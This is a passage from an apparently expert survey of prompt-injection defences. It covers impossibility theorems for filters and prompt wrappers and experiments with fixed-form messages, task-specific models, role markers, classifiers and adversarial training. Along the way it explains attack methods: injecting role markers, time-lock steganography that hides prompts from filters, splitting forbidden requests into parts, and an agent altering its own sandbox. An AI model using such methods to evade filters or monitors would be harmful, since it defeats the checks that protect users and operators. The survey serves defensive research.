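The Decoder, a technology news site, calls OpenAI's comparison with online scams misleading, and the comparison does have some important limits. A story that fools one employee may not fool another, but an attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others because they have the same weights. If a company caps each refund at $50 and its model handles 10,000 conversations a day, a single trick could cost it $500,000 a day without any refund exceeding the cap. The company would also need to limit total refunds.

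An attacker can also practise on a copy of the target model, which a con artist can't do with a human target. OpenAI's automated attacker tries an injection on a simulated victim and revises it several times based on the responses before settling on a final version. Unlike outsiders, it can see the victim's full reasoning, but anyone with access to the same product can practise privately by trial and error.

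Some controls that work for people don't work for agents. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports several examples from Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security who contributes to OWASP. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent could carry out the attack using only commands on the list. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of its own sandbox. The sandbox failure is an ordinary design mistake, since a confined program should never be able to change its own limits. The list failure is harder to fix, because whoever approves commands one by one may be relying on a sensible person to decide when to use them. Fogel also notes that attacks on agents can unfold in minutes, which leaves little time for manual review.

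When a reader compared AI systems with human assistants, Schneier replied that it matters whether the two make the same kinds of mistakes, as well as how often they make them. Organisations have had a very long time to learn what mistakes people make, and they designed their safeguards accordingly. They have only a few years of experience with models, which are still changing.

The comparison holds best where an employer can list the permitted actions in advance and estimate the worst loss from each, as with refunds. It is weaker for an agent that operates someone's browser, because the agent can do much of what that person can do online. The closest equivalent to a refund cap that OpenAI describes is a mechanism that detects when an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for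 confirmation, but confirmation helps only if the user notices that something is wrong.

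## Proofs about what defences cannot guarantee

David C argues informally that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to prove similar claims mathematically. Some of their theorems concern a model's internal workings, some concern filters on its input or output, and one would apply equally to a human clerk. Most of the mathematics is sound, but the assumptions leave more room for useful defences than the papers' titles suggest.

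### Recovering who wrote a text

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) consider models that process trusted instructions and untrusted text through the same embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and the same layers. A model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory, should depend on what the untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. Pant and colleagues call this property semantic-faithful control. A model has it if, after any trusted instructions, it gives each control decision the same probability for any two untrusted texts with the same meaning, such as a sentence and the same sentence encoded in base64.

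Their proof starts with a detector that has to guess, from a model's internal representation of a text, whether the text is trusted. If half of the texts are trusted, the best possible detector has an error rate of

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted texts. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, so the detector can be perfect only if there is no overlap. Pant and colleagues then point out that untrusted text enters the computation behind the control decisions, since the model otherwise couldn't answer questions about it. Finally, training covers only finitely many ways of encoding a given meaning, so good behaviour on those doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. They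 conclude that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

Suppose the distance is 0.98, so that the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. That average error is not an attacker's success rate. Imagine that 2% of trusted texts and 2% of untrusted texts produce the same mix of representations, and that the others never coincide. A detector that treats the overlap as trusted misses 2% of untrusted texts, while one that treats it as untrusted misses none but flags 2% of genuine instructions as untrusted. Both have an average error of 1%, but an attacker who learns to write texts that fall in the overlap will always get past the first detector and never the second. Even if a text gets through, the model may not act on it. If an attacker did succeed 1% of the time and attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would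 be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Attempts aren't independent if the attacker learns from failures or keeps sending the same text.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) measured how much an attacker's choice of text can matter by testing an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. Emails from a fixed set made it send an email in 0.67% of cases. When another model wrote the emails and revised them after each failure, the figure was 96.7%. That model's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so most of the increase came from choosing the text well rather than from repeated attempts. Pant and colleagues give a version of their formula in which the attacker chooses texts to minimise the distance, but they don't estimate that distance for any model.

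The error formula is a standard result in statistics. The error is above zero only if the representations overlap, and Pant and colleagues prove overlap only for the input embeddings, where the word "the" has the same vector in a system prompt as in an email. Control decisions depend on later layers, whose vectors also reflect position and context. Pant and colleagues assume overlap there too, arguing that a model with full separation couldn't process user input in the same space as instructions. This doesn't follow, because a model could record the source of the text in one coordinate of each vector and use all the others for both instructions and user input.

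They also compared the internal representations of 300 system prompt passages and 300 user messages in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is higher for more distinct distributions, rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. However, two distributions can be close by this measure without overlapping. The two sets of text also differed in content, not just in source. Ye and colleagues' experiment, which put identical text in different role markers, is better evidence that real models confuse system and user text.

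The last step of the proof has a more serious gap. Pant and colleagues show that training doesn't certify the model's behaviour on some encoding, and infer that the model fails on it. Testing an addition program on a thousand sums doesn't certify its other answers either, but the program may still be correct, and someone may be able to prove this from its code. Similarly, a model that refuses everything and never calls a tool satisfies semantic-faithful control on every encoding. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that training on examples can't provide a guarantee by itself.

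Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model can have this property and still forward the user's files whenever an email asks for them, provided it does so however the request is encoded. A model can also refuse almost every attack and lack the property, because it is enough that re-encoding a request changes the probability of refusal from 99.9% to 99.8%. In Pant and colleagues' test, two models refused all five attacks, and only the length and wording of their answers changed. Earlier work they cite provides better evidence of a real violation, since researchers turned refusals into compliance by appending strings with no relevant meaning to harmful requests.

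The theorem doesn't apply to models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or to typed attention, which blocks untrusted tokens from influencing certain computations. It also doesn't apply if a policy engine outside the model makes the control decisions. Pant and colleagues also exempt designs that give instructions and data different embeddings. A design outside the theorem's scope can still be insecure. Different embeddings, for example, only mark where each token came from. The untrusted text still reaches the control decisions, and the model still has to learn how to use the marking.

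### Rewriting prompts before the model reads them

Some defences are wrappers that rewrite each prompt before passing it on. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, give every prompt a score for how badly the model behaves in response, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. They prove that a wrapper can't have all three of the following properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
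- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe.

The proof assumes that some prompts are safe and some unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the threshold.

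The general proof works the same way. The set of prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged is closed, which means roughly that it contains every point its members approach. This set includes the whole safe region. In a connected space, the safe region can't be closed, so its members approach some point outside it. That point scores exactly at the threshold, and the wrapper leaves it unchanged.

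Bhatt and colleagues checked the about 360 theorems of their theory with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. This shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe language models.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed failure may be a single prompt exactly at the threshold, which is harmless if the developer has set the threshold cautiously. In the example with numbers, the failure disappears if a score of exactly 0.5 counts as safe, because a wrapper that lowers every larger number to 0.5 then has all three properties.

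They also prove stronger results under further assumptions. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between prompts, and the wrapper stretches distances by a factor of at most K. After wrapping, a prompt at distance d from the unchanged point scores at most L × K × d below the threshold, so the wrapper can't give nearby prompts much of a safety margin. A whole region of prompts stays unsafe if the score rises from that point more steeply than ℓ × (K + 1). Here ℓ is the largest change in score that the wrapper causes per unit of distance it moves a prompt. This condition mainly holds for wrappers that move prompts in directions where the score hardly changes.

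Bhatt and colleagues illustrated the theorem with an old OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which they scored on prompts that varied in how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. The prompts filled 82 cells of a grid, 66 of them unsafe. The researchers then built a continuous wrapper that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which the score fell fastest. With this wrapper, the three cells that the theorem predicted would remain unsafe did so, and 65 others were also unsafe. But a discontinuous wrapper, which the theorem doesn't cover, could move prompts by up to eight cells and left none unsafe.

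Another objection is that prompts are discrete sequences of tokens, with nothing between them. Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of scores extends to a continuous function on a connected space. But the guaranteed failure may be at a point between prompts, which no attacker can type. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a wrapper that makes every prompt safe and leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a defect, since such a wrapper is supposed to turn attacks into harmless prompts. But it does mean that later components can't detect that there was an attack, so any logging has to happen before the rewriting.

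The theorem doesn't cover a defence that rejects unsafe prompts, because rejection creates a sudden jump at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude output filters, human review and changes to the model's training. The theorem doesn't constrain defences when no prompt scores above the threshold. In earlier measurements of GPT-5-Mini, the highest score was 0.50, so a threshold of 0.50 would leave no unsafe prompts. The theorem also assumes the scores are given, whereas the hard part in practice is working out which prompts are unsafe.

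*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) contains another theorem based on smoothness. It assumes that a model's behaviour is an analytic function of its input, meaning a function so smooth that its values on any small region determine it everywhere. If a developer requires the model to match one such function on a region of harmful inputs and a different one on a region of benign inputs, no setting of the model's parameters can satisfy both requirements exactly. But analytic functions can approximate different requirements on separate regions as closely as one likes. Real prompts are also isolated points, so they don't fill regions as the theorem assumes.

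### Judging text by its effects

A developer may want to block text because of what it would do, such as a program that would delete someone's files. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. If a model can write any program, no filter can correctly decide in every case whether a program's behaviour is permissible.

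Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, assume that the model can produce every finite string. They show that a perfect filter, which blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden. Such an algorithm could serve as the filter. Conversely, given a perfect filter, one can decide whether a string is forbidden by running the model on one prompt and random seed after another until it produces the string, then applying the filter. The search always ends because the model can produce every string. If no algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, because one could correct a finite number of them with a list.

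Amer and colleagues also explain that a perfect filter exists if the length of outputs is limited, as with inputs, and that even infinitely many mistakes can be rare. For any distribution of outputs, a long enough finite list covers all but a tiny share of what the model produces. A filter that passes only the permitted strings on that list blocks every forbidden output and seldom blocks a permitted one. No one could compile this list for a real model, but its existence shows that undecidability alone doesn't imply a high error rate.

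However, a low average error doesn't limit the damage from attackers. Suppose that one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter half the time, and that each such output costs $10,000. Amer and colleagues' formula multiplies these three quantities to give an expected loss of at least $5 per use, however well the filter does on ordinary outputs.

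Input filters face a similar problem if a prompt can be a program. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute any computable function given the right prompt. They designed a simple machine with two tapes and instructions such as "move left", "write 1" and "jump if this cell is 0". The prompt lists the machine's instructions using an alphabet of 23 tokens. The model writes down each step as it executes it, and uses this record to work out what is on the tapes. A calculation that takes a Turing machine t steps takes the model on the order of t × log t steps.

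Qiu and colleagues constructed this model's weights by hand. They assumed exact arithmetic, unlimited reasoning steps, and attention that considers only the highest-scoring positions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training produces such a model. A filter that could always tell from the prompt whether their model would finish would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Limiting the number of steps would make the question decidable, but the filter might need as much computing power as the model.

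### Messages that the filter can't read

Glukhov and colleagues wanted a result that also holds for outputs of limited length, so they considered codes. An encoded forbidden text is still forbidden if the user can decode it, and the filter has no information about which codes the user knows. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second. A filter that blocks every text that might encode a forbidden one must therefore block every text.

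Requiring a filter to block everything that might be forbidden is unreasonably strict. Only someone who already had a particular dangerous recipe could write a code that turns it into a particular weather report. Attackers are more likely to use general-purpose codes, such as encryption, whose output usually looks odd. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually won't know the set of permitted outputs, and that the theorem doesn't apply to a filter that sees both the prompt and the output.

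Glukhov and colleagues also describe attacks that divide a forbidden text into permitted parts. A user can request the harmless components of a malicious program in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. They compare this to a loophole in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, where several robots each perform an innocent-looking step and together poison someone. Even if a model may reply only "yes" or "no", a user could have it spell out a text bit by bit. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions, which the model would have to answer accurately and the provider would have to overlook. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that censorship is a security problem, and recommend access controls and user monitoring instead of relying on ever better classifiers.

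Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that coded prompts can look ordinary to a filter that is much faster than the model it guards. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a chosen amount of computation to solve. In the version they use, the creator multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n. The solver must start with a number r, square it t times in succession, and find the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes must do the squarings one after another. The creator can get the same answer by raising r to a much smaller power, the remainder when 2<sup>t</sup> is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

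For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring 2 ten times and dividing the result by 77 leaves a remainder of 16. The creator instead divides 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2<sup>4</sup>, which is also 16. Real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits and a much larger t.

The attacker encrypts a harmful prompt, using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key. After further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted prompt look like random bits. A language model uses random bits to choose among likely next tokens, so the attacker has a small model write an innocent-looking prompt using these bits instead of truly random ones. The guarded model recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful prompt and carries it out. If time-lock puzzles exist, a filter much faster than the guarded model can't distinguish this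 text from innocent prompts.

The attack needs a model that someone has built to look for hidden messages, because an ordinary model would just answer the innocent prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that no fast filter works for every possible model, which leaves open whether one works for the models people use. They concede that looking for hidden messages is contrived behaviour, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often any existing filter will fail.

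The theorem also doesn't apply if a developer uses a filter as slow as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that the developer could then use the filter in place of the model. But a filter only has to answer yes or no, so a company could train it only for that and give it no access to tools. Ball and colleagues also prove results that hold against slower filters, but these require a model that shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use.

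Ball and colleagues construct a model and a definition of harm for which no practical output filter can distinguish harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter is slower than the model. Here an output is harmful if it conceals a message that would take an impractically long time to extract. This definition might represent a business plan whose bad effects appear only when someone carries it out, but not instructions that a user can read and follow immediately.

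### Claims that nobody can check

Even a filter with unlimited computing power can lack the facts it needs. Suppose an email asks an assistant to pay a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The assistant has the same evidence whether or not the statement is true, so it must pay with the same probability, p, in both cases. It wrongly pays with probability p if the statement is false and wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p if it is true, so the two error rates add up to one.

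This is the idea behind Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility theorem. It doesn't depend on how language models work, so it applies equally to a clerk in the accounts office. It also doesn't show that such indistinguishable cases always exist. An assistant that can look up the approval, ask the user or check a digital signature may be able to tell the cases apart. Each method verifies only some claims, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

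The refund example also shows why separating instructions from data isn't enough. The statement about the approval is data that the assistant needs to do its job. A system that never let an email influence its actions would refuse the refund even when the head of department had approved it.

Better classifiers wouldn't solve this problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that were identical except for one clause, which claimed authority in one email and was neutral in the other. Two versions of Meta's injection classifier, Prompt Guard, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone could probably train a classifier to recognise claims of authority, but the text alone wouldn't show which were true, as with OpenAI's example of the compliance email.

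### Guarantees from outside the model

Enforcement is easier if the harm is a specific action. Amer and colleagues prove that no filter can always tell from a program's text whether it will ever delete a file, but that a monitor can prevent every deletion without stopping any harmless program, by intervening only when a program is about to delete something. This requires that developers can list the harmful actions and that the monitor sees every action in time to stop it. It doesn't help if the harm lies in the content of a message, because the monitor must then judge text, as the filter did.

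Two papers from November 2026 extend this idea to agents. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* proves that an injected request is harmless if a monitor always denies it when untrusted content may have influenced the agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* applies a rule of this kind to tools. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof, verified in the proof-checking program Isabelle, covers almost any model behaviour, so it holds whether or not the model detects the attack. A leak counts as a violation only if a reference agent couldn't have reproduced it, which allows for disclosures that the agent's own plan requires.

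This guarantee covers only injections that each make a single call, on a schedule fixed in advance. It excludes untrusted planners, models whose compliance can depend on a secret, and tools whose replies depend on the call. The last exclusion seems to rule out an ordinary search engine. The rule also makes assistants less useful, because one that loses its sending tool when it reads an email can't answer that email.

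Together, the proofs rule out perfect protection within one shared channel if an attacker can write something indistinguishable from a legitimate message and the system must act on every legitimate message. They don't show that failures must be frequent. They also don't rule out protection from controls outside the model, or from models that keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The call for the NeurIPS workshop notes that existing systems with security guarantees tend to be less useful, and leaves open whether they have to be.

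## Experiments that restrict the input and what they cost

Proofs can't settle whether a secure system has to be less useful, so researchers have restricted models' input and measured the effect. The restrictions range from replacing free text with a form to training a model to ignore instructions that appear in the wrong place. A low attack success rate means little unless the researchers tried adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the defence being tested, because many defences stop only attacks designed without knowledge of them. A small loss of utility also means little if the researchers tested only tasks that the restriction allows.

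### Fixed forms and formal messages

Suppose a scheduling assistant accepts only messages that specify one of 5 actions (propose, accept, decline, move or cancel), one of 30 dates and one of 48 half-hour slots. There are 5 × 30 × 48 = 7,200 possible messages, so each carries about 13 bits. A finite-state automaton can recognise this language. For a given calendar, the developer could test the assistant on every message, which would take 20 hours at ten seconds each. An attacker can't use any of these messages to request a copy of the user's files, but can still send the most harmful of them, perhaps one that cancels an important meeting, so the software also has to check who sent each message.

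The form can't express many ordinary requests:

- Any afternoon next week except Wednesday.
- Could we make it 45 minutes?
- Three o'clock, but I'll be in Lisbon.
- Only if Priya can come.
- The same time every month.
- What should I read beforehand?

A designer can add fields for some of these. A choice of eight meeting lengths raises the number of possible messages to 57,600, and letting the sender invite any combination of 20 colleagues raises it to about 60 billion. Nobody could test that many one by one, but a short grammar still describes them all. The question about reading needs a free-text field, where a stranger can write anything.

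Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues measured what three agents lose when untrusted text is reduced to fixed forms (*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, 2025). They split each agent into a model that reads untrusted text but can't act and a model that acts but never sees that text. The first model can pass the second only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. In the shopping agent, the first model reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. In the scheduling agent, it turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots. In the bug-fixing agent, it turns a bug report into a category of bug and a list of suspicious places in the code, given by file and line number.

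| Agent | Utility with free text | Utility with fixed forms | Attack success with free text | Attack success with fixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Jacob and colleagues used only one attack text per agent. That matters less here because even a cleverer attack would reach the acting model as numbers and choices from a fixed list. Attackers can still lie, for example by praising a bad product or blaming the wrong file for a bug, but Jacob and colleagues don't count this as prompt injection. The scheduling agent may also have a gap. It copies the other person's meeting description into the user's calendar without showing it to the acting model. That model reads the calendar during its next job, so the description could reach it as free text unless the software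 hides it.

The utility figures depend heavily on the tasks. The scheduling test involved finding a free one-hour slot within a single week, which fits the form perfectly. In the shopping test, success meant buying a product with the right features at the right price. The researchers had a model write the reviews and added them to the test, so condensing them was unlikely to reduce success much. The bug reports came from real software projects, where people had described the problems in ordinary language. In that test, using the form reduced the agent's successes by about a third. This is probably the best guide of the three to how much fixed forms would reduce utility in open-ended work.

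CBCL (O'Connor, 2026), a message format for agents presented at LangSec's 2026 workshop, allows much more than a form does. A message is a bracketed list that begins with one of eight core verbs, such as "tell" or "ask". Agents can add vocabulary by sending each other dialects, which are named sets of definitions. A logistics dialect might define "track-shipment" as a template that expands into an ordinary "tell" message. Agents may use a dialect's words only inside a wrapper that starts with the dialect's name. The parser can therefore select the right rules before it reaches those words, and the language stays deterministic context-free however many dialects an agent installs. A dialect's templates can't refer to themselves, even indirectly. They must also stay within set limits on size, depth and time, and they can't redefine the core verbs.

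O'Connor proved 176 theorems about this design with the proof checker Lean. They show that the parser always stops, that it accepts exactly the messages in the formal grammar, and that installing a valid dialect keeps the language in its class. O'Connor extracted one parser directly from the proofs. A second parser, written for practical use, has no such proof, but its tests compare it with the first.

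The proofs cover parsing and template expansion, but not what messages mean or what agents do with them. A malicious dialect could define "track-shipment" to send the details of every parcel to the attacker without breaking any of the three rules. A signature could show who wrote the dialect but not whether the author is honest.

O'Connor argues that CBCL addresses the parsing weakness behind prompt injection, because the parser always separates definitions from content. But the content can be a quoted English sentence, which is still untrusted text if the receiving agent passes it to a language model. O'Connor's attack tests used endlessly expanding templates, deeply nested messages and attempts to redefine core verbs, so they don't measure how often attacks on a language model succeed. O'Connor also notes that the restrictions prevent a template from adding up the items on an invoice, computing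 a checksum, or checking that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation, so developers have to write ordinary code for these jobs.

### Models trained for one task

Some applications need free text but only for a single purpose, such as summarising product reviews. In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model for each purpose. They started from a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They had an ordinary instruction-following model write outputs for a set of harmless inputs, then trained the base model to turn each input into the matching output. The finished model takes reviews and returns a summary without ever receiving an instruction, so it should treat a command in a review as part of the review.

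Piet and colleagues tried this on seven tasks. The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. Only two of 23,400 attacked inputs worked. The Jatmo models' outputs were about as good as the original model's. However, the researchers devised the attacks themselves, and they compared quality only on tasks for which they had trained a model. Jatmo needs a new model for every prompt, which Piet and colleagues acknowledge makes it unsuitable for interactive chat, where each prompt occurs only once. A general-purpose assistant would therefore lose nearly all its utility.

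In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) tested the method again with HouYi, a program that generates attacks by recombining and altering earlier ones. They trained three small models to summarise beauty-product reviews and attacked each with 144 injections. Half were instructions to add a certain word to the summary, and half were instructions to reveal the date.

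| Model | Similarity to reference summaries (0 to 1) | Successful attacks out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, trained for the task | 0.29 | 14 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained for the task | 0.33 | 16 |
| Qwen 4B, trained for the task | 0.43 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instruction-following | 0.88 | 144 |

Training the models for one task clearly made them more resistant, but some attacks still worked. Suri and McCrae suggest that base models learn some tendency to follow commands from the tutorials and programming forums in their training data. Attacks that mixed languages or mentioned code worked particularly well. HouYi normally rewrites its attacks automatically, but Suri and McCrae gave it commands they had already rephrased with ChatGPT, so a fully adaptive search might have succeeded more often.

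They also conclude, on weak evidence, that better summarisers are easier to hijack. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, which gives it an unfair advantage on similarity, and unlike the other models it had learned to follow instructions. Without it, only three models remain, and two of them are almost level on both measures. Three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six. It's plausible that a model which understands reviews better also understands commands in them better, but testing this would take many more models.

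### Marking untrusted text

A general-purpose assistant has to accept both free text and free instructions, so developers try to teach the model which is which. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two well-known methods do this. StruQ puts untrusted text in its own message role, and the software that assembles the prompt prevents anything in the text from ending that role early. Developers then train the model on texts with simulated injections, paired with responses that ignore the injection. SecAlign adds a response that obeys the injection to each example and trains the model to prefer the one that ignores it. According to AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025), this produces a wider gap between the probabilities of the two responses and a more robust model than StruQ does.

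The results of such tests depend heavily on how researchers score them. In the evaluation that AIhub describes, the injection told the model to print a certain word, and an attack counted as successful only if the response began with that word. A model that finished the user's task and then printed the word would have passed.

Zverev and colleagues designed the SEP benchmark to measure the separation of instructions from data more directly. Each test adds a small extra task whose answer should contain a particular word. The score compares the model's responses when the task is among the instructions and when it is in the data. It counts only tasks that the model carries out when they are among the instructions, so a model can't score well just by being too weak to do them. Searching for a word can still produce false matches, since "cat" also occurs in "indicate". Chen and colleagues inspected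 1,024 responses and found 67 that the word test wrongly counted as successful attacks, so they had other models judge the responses as well.

Chen and colleagues used SEP to test Meta-SecAlign, a later version of the SecAlign method. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 98.1% to 1.8%, and average scores on six tests of general ability didn't fall. They then ran two search programs that tried up to 800 injections per text, revising them according to the model's responses. These succeeded on 89.1% and 84.6% of texts. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 95.1%, with only ten attempts per text. The defence therefore gave little protection against attackers who could make repeated attempts.

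ASIDE, a later design by Zverev and colleagues, marks data within the network's input by rotating the embedding of every data token. A word in an email therefore enters the network as a different vector from the same word in the user's request. Chen and colleagues note that their training method can be combined with such changes.

Many applications mark untrusted text much more crudely, by pasting it into a prompt template. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, studied Handlebars, a template tool originally designed for web pages. By default, it escapes inserted text, replacing characters such as angle brackets with harmless codes so that a browser won't treat the text as part of the page's structure. Escaping protects prompts less reliably than developers may assume, because different models use different role markers and escaping disables only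 those built from the characters that matter in HTML. Rashidi found that it broke every marker in three families that use angle brackets. It left all the markers intact in two others, which use hash signs or a role name followed by a colon. In a sixth family, a third of the markers survived.

Rashidi ran 5,760 trials on four models. One kind of attack told the model to abandon its task and print a code.

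| Model | Attack success, raw text | Attack success, escaped text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Escaping helped only with the markers it altered. On GPT-4o mini, it cut the success rate of attacks using one angle-bracket family from 56% to 12%, but attacks using colons succeeded every time with or without it. An attacker who knows the template will choose markers that survive. GPT-3.5 Turbo also followed almost every injected command that had no markers, and escaping can't stop those commands. The equivalence principle applies here again, because the escaping was correct for a browser's parser but the text went to a model that interprets it differently.

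### Filtering suspicious text

A filter leaves the model unchanged and removes texts that look like attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters and ways of marking text on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles email, travel, banking and similar work. The results below are for a small open model, Qwen3-4B, averaged over five kinds of attack. Spotlighting puts markers around the untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Prompt Guard and PIGuard are classifiers.

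| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |

On harmless inputs, the classifiers don't seem to reduce utility, and the two-point increase amounts to 2 tasks out of 97. But during an attack, the filter discards the whole email or web page, including the information the user needed. An attacker who can't hijack an agent could therefore add a suspicious sentence to a page to stop the agent from reading it.

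He and colleagues tested these defences only with attacks written in advance. Even so, spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of attacks that imitated the model's own role markers, from 46.2% to 45.7%. PIGuard did worse on a second benchmark. Adaptive attackers would presumably succeed more often, since they can rephrase an injection until the filter accepts it.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers search for attacks that work on their own model and train it to resist them. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes large-scale adversarial training with an automated attacker that produces both injections and jailbreaks. Finding more successful attacks would plausibly lead to a safer model.

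He and colleagues found that training a model on more attacks can give a weaker defence. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.8% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.4% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, then tested both copies with three new kinds of attack on 40 tasks. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's collection 47.5% of the time and the other copy 27.5% of the time. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons, which used a different model or training method.

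Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the main result is 19 hijacked tasks for one copy of the model and 11 for the other. If the two copies were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The other comparisons differed by only one or two tasks. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the percentages overstate how often attacks would succeed on a typical task. Both copies had adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show that this training made either copy easier to hijack than a model without it.

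The proposed explanation is more convincing than the comparison. An automated attacker is rewarded for succeeding, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to repeat the trick in new words. RL-Hammer and PISmith encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. He et al. instead had a model describe the trick behind each injection, and rewarded their attacker, PIPETTE, for finding tricks missing from its collection. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B, and training on it gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four comparisons. So a large collection does no harm as long as it isn't mostly repetition.

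Adversarial training can make an agent worse at harmless tasks. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of harmless AgentDojo tasks before training, but only about 16% after it was trained to imitate recorded safe behaviour in the presence of injections from RL-Hammer or PISmith. An agent that can no longer finish its user's tasks may also be unable to finish an attacker's, so some of its apparent security could come from lost ability. He et al. largely avoided this loss by training the agent to check, before each action, whether the text it had just read contained an attempt to redirect it and whether the action served the user's request. They scored its performance on the whole task and also gave it feedback on individual tokens. Llama trained this way completed 41.2% of the harmless tasks.

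They then let search programs revise each injection up to about 250 times. The revised injections hijacked the trained agents on at most 10% of the 40 tasks and the untrained agents on up to 92.5%. However, the programs used a small attacking model and received no information about the defence. Papers often use "adaptive" both for attacks that learn from failures, like these, and for attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, but He and colleagues distinguish the two. An attacker who knew that the agent compares each action with the user's request could try to make a harmful action look like part of that request.

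### A better target for training

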